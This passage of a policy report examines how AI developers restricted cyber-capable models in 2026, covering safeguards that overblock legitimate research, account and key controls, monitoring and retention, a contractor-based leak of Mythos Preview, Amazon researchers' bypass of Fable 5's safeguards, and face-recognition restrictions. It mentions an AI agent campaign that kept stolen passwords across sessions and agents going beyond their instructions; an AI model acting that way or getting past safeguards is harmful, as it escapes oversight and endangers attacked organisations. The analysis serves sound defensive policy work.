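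Averages also obscure how unevenly the safeguards affect users. A novelist may never trigger a classifier, but Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Because the two share a model, the safeguards probably account for most of that gap, even though the test isn't mainly about security. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on its less capable Opus 5.

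Blocking legitimate requests by mistake can frustrate customers and weaken the restriction. Customers who lose too much work this way may move to a rival with weaker safeguards or ask an approved colleague to run their requests.

### Controls on approved accounts

An approved account is valuable to a thief because it gives access to the capability without the checks. Ordinary passwords and texted codes offer limited protection, because a fake login page can trick the user into typing them in. Phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a passkey, uses a secret that never leaves the user's device or password manager and works only with the genuine site.

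From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual members of its cyber programme who used its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* (2026), this setting disables passwords, shortens login sessions and removes account recovery by email or text message. OpenAI's support staff can't help users who lose all their keys. Organisations may instead attest that their own single sign-on resists phishing.

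At that stage a passkey stored in software was enough. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey, which is much harder to copy to another device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of model access. This is a sensible penalty because it removes access to the risky capability while letting people continue their other work.

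Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant sign-in for its upper two tiers. On 15 December 2026, it will extend this rule to Defense Access, the lowest tier, and stop allowing that tier to use API keys, which are codes that let a program use the model without a person logging in. Until then, API keys in that tier must expire within seven days.

Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. If someone steals a one-year key at a random moment and nobody notices, they can use it for about six months on average. With a seven-day key, the average is three and a half days. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with a system in which each program proves its identity to get temporary credentials, which often last about an hour.

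Anthropic also limits where approved users can work. On its developer platform, an administrator has to assign the access to a workspace other than the default one and add only the people who need it. Work for the organisation's own customers goes in a separate workspace without the access, unless Anthropic has approved that service. On the smaller Team plan, administrators can't divide access this way, so every user gets it.

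The upper tiers have caps of 75 and 25 users, including all administrators. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. An organisation can add only members of the team named in its application.

Anthropic's software can enforce the rules on keys, workspaces and user numbers. Anthropic relies on the customer's attestation for background checks and company-controlled devices. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion for activity that breaks its policies, but it has to detect that activity first.

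### Monitoring and confidentiality

Each step of an attack may look harmless on its own, so a company that checks every request and then discards it can miss a campaign that runs across many sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Stored records also help a company notice when someone starts using a customer's account in an unusual way.

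In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff can't normally read these conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

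Many businesses objected. They had paid for zero data retention, under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations. Banks, law firms and drug companies handle information that only certain people may see. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a business may have to notify all its clients and change contracts before another supplier can store their data. Anthropic also faced commercial pressure. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August.

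The exemptions now work as follows:

- Eligible businesses can use Fable without retention until Anthropic's new storage system is ready for them.
- Members of the Cyber Verification Program must accept retention on all the models it covers, unless their organisation already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos.
- An exempt member can do its own security work without retention, but a product it builds for customers under the programme must have retention switched on.
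- Individual subscribers have no exemption, since Anthropic already kept their conversations.

The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer keeps the 30 days of records in its own cloud storage and holds the encryption keys. Software scans the records for signs of serious misuse. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer and Anthropic each get an alert when the software finds something, but Anthropic can't open the conversations that triggered it. Abdullahi describes the alert in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* as a short file with the type of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back.

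Having customers investigate alerts themselves should work well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief has stolen an employee's login or an AI agent has gone beyond its instructions. It works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because a dishonest firm would be investigating itself and Anthropic would have only the alerts as evidence. An honest firm could also dismiss a real warning because its staff don't recognise the attack. Anthropic could reduce these risks by suspending access when a customer repeatedly closes serious alerts without a convincing explanation, or by requiring an independent reviewer whom both sides trust.

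Finding and fixing mistaken blocks, one of Anthropic's original reasons for keeping the data, is also much harder without the text of the requests. OpenAI is testing a method that would go further and hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview reportedly failed on the day Anthropic announced the model. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it without approval since 7 April. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they got in through an outside contractor's systems, apparently with help from someone who worked for a contractor.

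The incident came to light because the users talked to a journalist, giving Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's systems. Its statement does not suggest that its own monitoring had detected the users first. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access.

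The users reportedly did little harm. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays that they used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity, and described their motive as curiosity. That account comes from the users and an unnamed source, and it does not address whether anyone with worse intentions found the same route without disclosing it.

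David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports him. If each of 2,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. For a single team of 75, it is about 7%. But capping the size of each team doesn't limit the total number of people with access, and with 100 such teams a leak would be almost certain. Lindner also concluded, without offering evidence, that China must already have the model.

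Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but the weak point was a supplier. Contractors who test, label or maintain a model may have access to it without going through the checks required of customers. A company should therefore hold contractors to the same rules as customers on sign-in, keys and user numbers, and give each of their employees a separate account that it can shut off. Its servers should check every request to a restricted model against a list of approved users, wherever the request comes from. Contracts should require suppliers to report a suspected breach within a day or so, and the company should test whether they can do so.

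### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired a law firm to lead a review.

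On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI subscriptions that a unit in the ministry was using. It continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity services.

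Microsoft reached this decision without reading any of the unit's files. Smith said the reviewers had used the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, because Microsoft had promised to keep customers' content private. He credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. A few months earlier, Microsoft had said a previous review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

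The case shows how much a provider's view depends on what it sells:

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with 30-day retention | Patterns across prompts and outputs; the text of flagged conversations | What the customer does with the answers |
| Hosted model with zero retention | Each request as it passes through | Patterns that emerge over days or weeks |
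| Hosted model with records in the customer's storage | Alerts and basic details about them | The conversations behind an alert |
| Cloud storage and computing | Which services the customer buys, how much it uses and where | The content of the files |
| Software on the customer's own servers | Sales and support records | Almost everything |

It would be a mistake for Microsoft to start reading customers' files, because privacy promises protect hospitals and journalists as well as intelligence agencies. But it could have asked more questions based on the information it already had. An intelligence unit that needs an enormous amount of storage abroad should have to explain why, and a contract can give the provider the right to send in an independent auditor if the explanation is poor.

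Withdrawal also came too late to stop the unit from keeping the recordings. According to the Guardian, the unit appears to have moved them out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first report, well before Microsoft acted. A provider that suspects serious misuse should consider suspending the service while it investigates, although this could badly harm an innocent customer.

### Signs that a restriction is failing

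A company, or an outside reviewer with access to its records, should look for these signs:

- Requests reach the restricted model from an account, network or supplier that isn't on the approved list.
- One login is active in two distant places at once, or a small team produces far more work than its members could direct.
- A customer's usage no longer fits its application, such as a firm approved to protect its own code that keeps asking about other companies' systems.
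- Nobody can produce a complete list of the suppliers and contractors with access.
- Former employees or finished projects still have working accounts or keys.
- The company has never checked whether customers have the security controls they attested to.
- A large customer closes every alert as harmless, or never gets one.
- Blocks drop sharply after an update, but the company hasn't repeated its tests of whether the safeguards still stop dangerous requests.
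- Honest users complain about blocks for months without getting a correction or a route to apply for access.
- Staff decide to remove a user, and the user can still reach the model the next day.
- The company learns about misuse from journalists, victims or the users themselves before its own monitoring finds it.

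## Deciding when to widen or end a restriction

Restricting a capability only delays wider access, because other developers will eventually offer something similar. Until then, honest people outside the programme go without it. A company should therefore decide at the start what has to happen before it widens access, and what evidence would show that it has happened.

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that releasing such models widely would require better safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. It promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed, and it published a first update in May. But it set no target for repairs, so nobody could check later whether the restriction had lasted long enough.

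### Reasons to widen or narrow access

A company has good reason to widen access when its safeguards improve, when defenders have repaired the software most at risk, or when attackers can already get the same capability elsewhere. It should narrow access when someone defeats the safeguards, when approved users misuse or leak the capability, or when new tests show that the model can do more than the company thought.

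| Reason | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Widen: better safeguards | Outside testers spend weeks on the public version and cannot get the blocked capability | Users complain less about blocks |
| Widen: defences in place | Most serious flaws have a fix, and users have installed it | The number of flaws found |
| Widen: available elsewhere | An unrestricted model completes the same tasks at a similar cost | A rival announces a comparable model |
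| Narrow: safeguards defeated | The bypass gives attackers something they cannot get from other tools | Someone has found a bypass |
| Narrow: misuse or leaks | Logs show approved accounts attacking other people's systems, or strangers using the model | One unexplained spike in use |
| Narrow: stronger than expected | New tests, with more time or better tools, produce attacks that earlier tests did not | A higher score on a general benchmark |

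A rival's restricted model is a weak reason to widen access, because attackers may not be able to get the rival's model either. If two companies each widened access because the other had a similar model, both could release a capability that neither would have released alone.

### Mythos from April to November 2026

| Date | What happened | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing | Restricted from the start |
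| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations | Wider |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners | Wider, with a safeguarded public version |
| 12 June | A US order leads Anthropic to switch off both new models | Closed |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations | Partly restored |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, a day after the government lifts the controls | Mostly restored |
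| August | More defenders get Mythos 5's cyber capabilities through security companies | Wider |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 goes to a set of US organisations | Narrow again for the new model |
| 6 October | Glasswing's members move into the Cyber Verification Program | Wider, by application |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 goes to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists | Wider for vetted users |

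Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first expansion, which added members from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion did not depend on better safeguards, but each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

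Admitting defenders in this order is sensible, but the enlarged programme still left most of them out. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools. The programme had about 200 members, which is at most one in a thousand of them.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5. This was consistent with the announcement because Fable 5 passed flagged requests to a weaker model, which kept those capabilities from the public. Anthropic could therefore release the model's other capabilities without solving the harder problem of telling a defender from an attacker.

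In October, Anthropic replaced its chosen list of partners with a programme to which any qualifying security team could apply. Existing Glasswing members moved to the programme's top tier. Anthropic also began to offer looser safeguards on its newest Opus and Sonnet models, not only on Mythos.

Test results suggest that a restriction on Mythos alone would have been too narrow because it would have missed a stronger model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1.

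Price also limits who can use a model. Once their free credits ran out, partners paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million they received. Mythos 5.2 costs 68% less, at $8 and $40, which matters to a small security firm with thousands of files to scan.

### The US order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

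Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, and Glasswing partners could presumably keep working with Mythos Preview.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite safeguards meant to prevent this. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

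If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new and did not justify withdrawing the model. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and by its account the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials had other evidence.

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and quick warnings about serious bypasses. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the broader explanation that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Neither side named a standard that Fable had failed on 12 June and met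 on 30 June, so other developers could not tell what kind of bypass would lead to an order against them.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no leading developer could release anything. It also began drafting a way to score bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, using four questions:

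- How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first question. Anthropic proposed this scale after the order had forced it to switch off its two newest models, so it had an interest in a scale that treats such cases as minor. Even so, the questions would let a company and a government argue about the same facts.

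The episode also showed the drawback of being able to suspend access only for everyone at once. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls, and in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) it advised developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A company that can cut off one country, one feature or one group of accounts may be able to keep serving everyone else. But nationality checks require more personal data and would shut out foreign defenders who have done nothing wrong.

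### Restrictions that move and restrictions that expire

OpenAI has moved its tightest restriction from one cyber model to the next, starting with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. By November, GPT-6 Cyber was harder to get access to than GPT-5.6 Cyber. Anthropic similarly gave Mythos 5.1 in September to a smaller group than was already using older Mythos models.

This approach lets a company start each model with a small group and learn from it. But releasing a newer model does not make an older one safe. If a hospital has not repaired a flaw that GPT-5.4-Cyber can exploit, it is still vulnerable after GPT-6 Cyber is released.

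The Chinese developer Z.ai instead published the test scores of its model GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Everyone knew the restriction would end, which gave defenders a reason to hurry. However, two weeks is very little time, and Z.ai could not restrict the weights again once it had published them.

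### Whether defenders used the time

Large software makers used their early access to Mythos Preview well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April alone, about as many as in the previous 14 months. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

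These partners have paid engineers who can check a report, write a fix and send it to users. But much of the world's software depends on open-source projects, where a few maintainers, often volunteers, do all of this work. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. By its May update, it had reported 530 serious flaws. Maintainers had fixed 75 of them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

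In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Publishing full details right away would have helped attackers, but Anthropic had already begun a public ledger where it lists a coded fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report and later reveals the details.

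The most detailed outside count comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his November count as 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Anthropic had not responded to the magazine's request for comment.

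Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its own dashboard. It counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Garrity counted only entries that the ledger marks as fixed. His earlier article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), makes it possible to compare both counts over time:

| Count | Early September | 2 November | Change |
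|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed in the ledger | 2,096 | 4,866 | +2,770 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Fix released, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity treats the 15 new fixes as evidence that repairs have stalled. That looks too harsh, since the dashboard shows that maintainers released about 200 fixes in the same period. But Anthropic's own figures also show a growing backlog. Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, and they received about 13 new reports for every new fix this autumn.

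The total of 37,966 is a poor measure of success or failure because it includes every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, whether or not anyone had checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. That rate may not apply to the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings for review.

Garrity also counted more than 1,600 duplicates and saw them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates are therefore mostly a sign of poor sorting, which still wastes maintainers' time when they receive the same bug twice. Garrity's concern about delay does have some support, because he also found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched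 before Anthropic reported them.

Claude's severity ratings also tend to be higher than maintainers' ratings. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were awaiting assessment. One project may not be typical, but every mistaken report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

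Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Garrity traces to Anthropic. He thinks this suggests that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the project.

The public counts also leave out much of Glasswing's work. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen points out that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own software. The counts therefore cover the part of the project that relied most on volunteers, and they probably make the overall result look worse than it was.

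Still, the backlog shows that reviewers were in short supply, and Anthropic itself describes human review as the step that limits the pace. At launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits, for open-source fixes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can help maintainers write patches, but people still have to check each report and test each fix. More money for reviewers and maintainers would probably have achieved more than a longer restriction.

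### How long a restriction matters

A restriction loses most of its value once anyone can download a model with the same capability. Estimates of how soon this happens vary with the method and the skill measured. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Lee and Barry of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that the open models also cost much less to run.

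The gap in general ability is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed ones, and that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A company restricting a cyber capability should not rely on the general figure, because a model can be close to the best at writing and further behind at hacking.

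Six to seven months after 7 April 2026 is October or early November, so the time gained by restricting Mythos Preview may already have run out. That date is uncertain. If the researchers could compare open models only with publicly available closed models, open models probably lag further behind a restricted one.

Tom Uren argued as early as June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that the debate over Mythos was pointless. He agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which were urging organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. He was right that no company could keep the capability from criminals for good, but a half-year delay is still valuable to anyone who can repair their software in that time.

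| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Maintainers fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | About two weeks on average, as of May |
| An open-weight model catches up in general ability | About three months (Raschka) |
| An open-weight model catches up in cybersecurity | Four to seven months (AISI); six to seven months (Lee and Barry) |
| Other companies build models like Mythos | Six to 12 months from June 2026, by Anthropic's forecast |
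| Maintainers clear the reported open-source flaws at this autumn's pace | About three and a half years |

The last row divides the 4,458 flaws without a fix in November by roughly 104 fixes a month. The result is rough because maintainers will reject some reports and receive many more. The two-week average may also be too optimistic. When Anthropic published it, maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the serious flaws the company had reported, and difficult flaws usually take longest to fix.

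How long a restriction is worth keeping depends on how quickly defenders repair the flaws. In the earlier example, restricting a model prevented 20 break-ins a month but stopped excluded defenders from preventing five. The benefit shrinks as defenders repair the software that attackers would have targeted. Let *B* be the monthly benefit at the start, *C* the monthly cost and *h* the number of months it takes to repair half the remaining flaws. If the cost stays constant, the benefit falls to the level of the cost after *t* months, where:

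*B* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) = *C*, so *t* = *h* × log₂(*B*/*C*)

With *B* = 20 and *C* = 5, *t* is twice *h*. If defenders repair half the remaining flaws every two months, the company should lift the restriction after four months. If repairing half takes them a year, the restriction would be worth keeping for two years, but an open-weight model would probably make it useless after about six months, when about 71% of the flaws would remain.

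A company has little control over how fast its rivals move, but it can help shorten *h*. It can pay for reviewers, send maintainers a tested fix with each report, and hold back minor findings until the maintainers have dealt with the serious ones.

Even after a fix is finished, users are exposed until they install it. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before they release it as an update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had done much the same for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

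This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so it does not prove that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in general. But it does mean a company should check how many users have installed the fixes, not just how many fixes exist, before ending a restriction. Anthropic cautions on its dashboard that its count of patched flaws does not guarantee that the patches have been widely installed.

### A registration rule that Microsoft dropped

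Companies sometimes end restrictions. In 2024, Microsoft required customers to register before using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. By 2026, customers could use most of those models without registering.

Microsoft's decision to drop registration is easy to defend. Anyone could already open a ChatGPT account, and several other companies sold comparable language models, so people Microsoft turned away had plenty of alternatives. Registration mainly delayed honest customers. Microsoft also hosts the models, so it can monitor their use and bring registration back if misuse rises.

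Microsoft kept requiring registration for face identification, although other companies also sell it. Much of the harm comes from each service's ordinary customers, such as a police force that acts on a false match. A supplier that checks how its customers use the service can prevent some of those errors even if its competitors check nothing. By contrast, a restriction on a cyber model achieves little once a good substitute is freely available, because an attacker needs only one supplier.

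## Face recognition and voice cloning from 2018 to 2026

Companies have restricted cyber models for less than a year but face recognition since 2018, which is long enough to see what happened when some suppliers held back and others kept selling. Voice cloning offers a second comparison, because Microsoft has vetted customers for it since 2021 while several start-ups sold similar tools to anyone who gave an email address.

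### What the large companies promised

Before Microsoft had a public policy on police use of facial recognition, it refused to sell the software to a California law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* reports that the company concluded officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. GeekWire reports that Microsoft also refused a foreign city that wanted the software for cameras in public spaces. In 2023 the company gave a milder reason for the California refusal, calling this use "premature", according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric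 tech*.

Google announced in December 2018 that it would not sell general-purpose face recognition through its cloud service until it had worked through the policy questions. The celebrity recognition service it launched later was a narrow exception.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies made public commitments within four days:

- IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition and analysis software, as Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, reported.
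- Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition service for a year to give Congress time to pass rules. In Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company made an exception for groups that rescue trafficking victims and find missing children.
- Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights", according to Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*.

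Amazon had faced the most criticism. In a 2018 test, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots (Fortune, 2020). Amazon disputed the test. Also in 2018, police in Orlando, one of two forces in an Amazon pilot, let their contract lapse after civil liberties groups and some Amazon investors objected, according to *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* (Detrick, 2018).

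The companies gave up little business by making their 2020 promises. TRT World's *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in banning face-recognition sales to police* points out that none of the three was a major supplier to police and that Microsoft had no US police customers. Less famous companies, including NEC, Idemia and Gemalto, dominated government contracts, and they made no such promise that week. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that if responsible companies left the market to others, Black Americans would not necessarily be better off, and he called on Congress to act. The ACLU replied that Microsoft was lobbying for weak rules that would legitimise police use.

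### How the promises held up

| Company | Commitment | What it leaves open | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No face recognition by or for US police departments (2020); approval for every face recognition customer (2022) | The police ban does not mention federal agencies or foreign police | Ban still in its product documentation |
| Amazon | No face comparison by police in criminal investigations (2020) | Missing persons, armies, other Rekognition features | Extended in 2021 with no end date |
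| IBM | No general-purpose face recognition (2020) | Systems built for a particular customer | £54.7 million UK government contract (2023) |
| Google | No general-purpose face recognition for cloud customers (2018) | Celebrity recognition; face matching in Google Photos | Dropped a broader pledge on surveillance (2025) |

Microsoft's police ban has the clearest wording. Its documentation bars customers from using its cloud face recognition, or allowing its use, "by or for" a US police department, which also rules out searches that a contractor runs for the police. The ban has no obvious end, since Congress has not passed the law Microsoft asked for.

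Amazon's rule is narrower. In May 2021, the company extended its pause on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, without explaining why or for how long, according to Associated Press' *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*. When the FBI confirmed that it was using Rekognition, Amazon said the pause had only ever applied to police forces conducting criminal investigations, as Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports. The FBI also investigates crimes, so this defence depends on how Amazon defines a police force, or on which Rekognition features the FBI uses. A former employee has also alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon says it has kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

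The rule does not mention armies. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military department had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse them with Rekognition. The department had told Amazon it planned a face recognition project. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians to Amazon’s AI face scanner*, the military reportedly used the software early in the war to look for hostages and suspected militants.

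Amazon has a more general policy against unlawful tracking, but it may not be free to enforce it. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* describes earlier reporting that the $1.2 billion cloud contract Israel signed with Amazon and Google stops either company from cutting off government or military customers on its own initiative. Microsoft, under a different contract, was able to disable some services for an Israeli unit in 2025. The reports show why a company should check, before signing a contract, that it will still be able to enforce its usage policy. They do not establish that Amazon broke its rules or that the military used Rekognition unlawfully.

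IBM's promise to back off facial recognition applied to "general purpose" technology. Three years after making it, the company agreed to build a biometric matching platform for Britain's Home Office, as Wilding revealed in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The contract covers immigration control, passports and visas, and police investigations, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. TechSpot adds that a later phase includes face matching for police.

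IBM says in its defence that the platform cannot process video and is not used for mass surveillance. A system for one customer is arguably not general-purpose, so the contract may fit the wording of IBM's promise. But it is hard to reconcile with the purpose IBM had given for that promise. In September 2020 the company described searches of one face against many as the type of face recognition most likely to enable mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Slashdot's *IBM Returns to the Facial Recognition Market*. Identifying a suspect from a database is such a search.

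In early 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a commitment not to use AI for harmful technologies, including weapons and surveillance, according to Common Dreams' *Probes Reveal Depth of Big Tech Complicity in Israel's AI-Driven Gaza Slaughter*. The change did not in itself put a face recognition service on sale. Google had withheld face recognition from developers but offered consumers a version of it in Google Photos, which groups pictures by face. The New York Times had reported in 2024 that Israel was using Google Photos to identify suspects.

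### Emotion and gender inference

In 2022, Microsoft vetted face recognition customers and also withdrew features intended to infer a person's emotions, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and make-up. New customers could not get these features from 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

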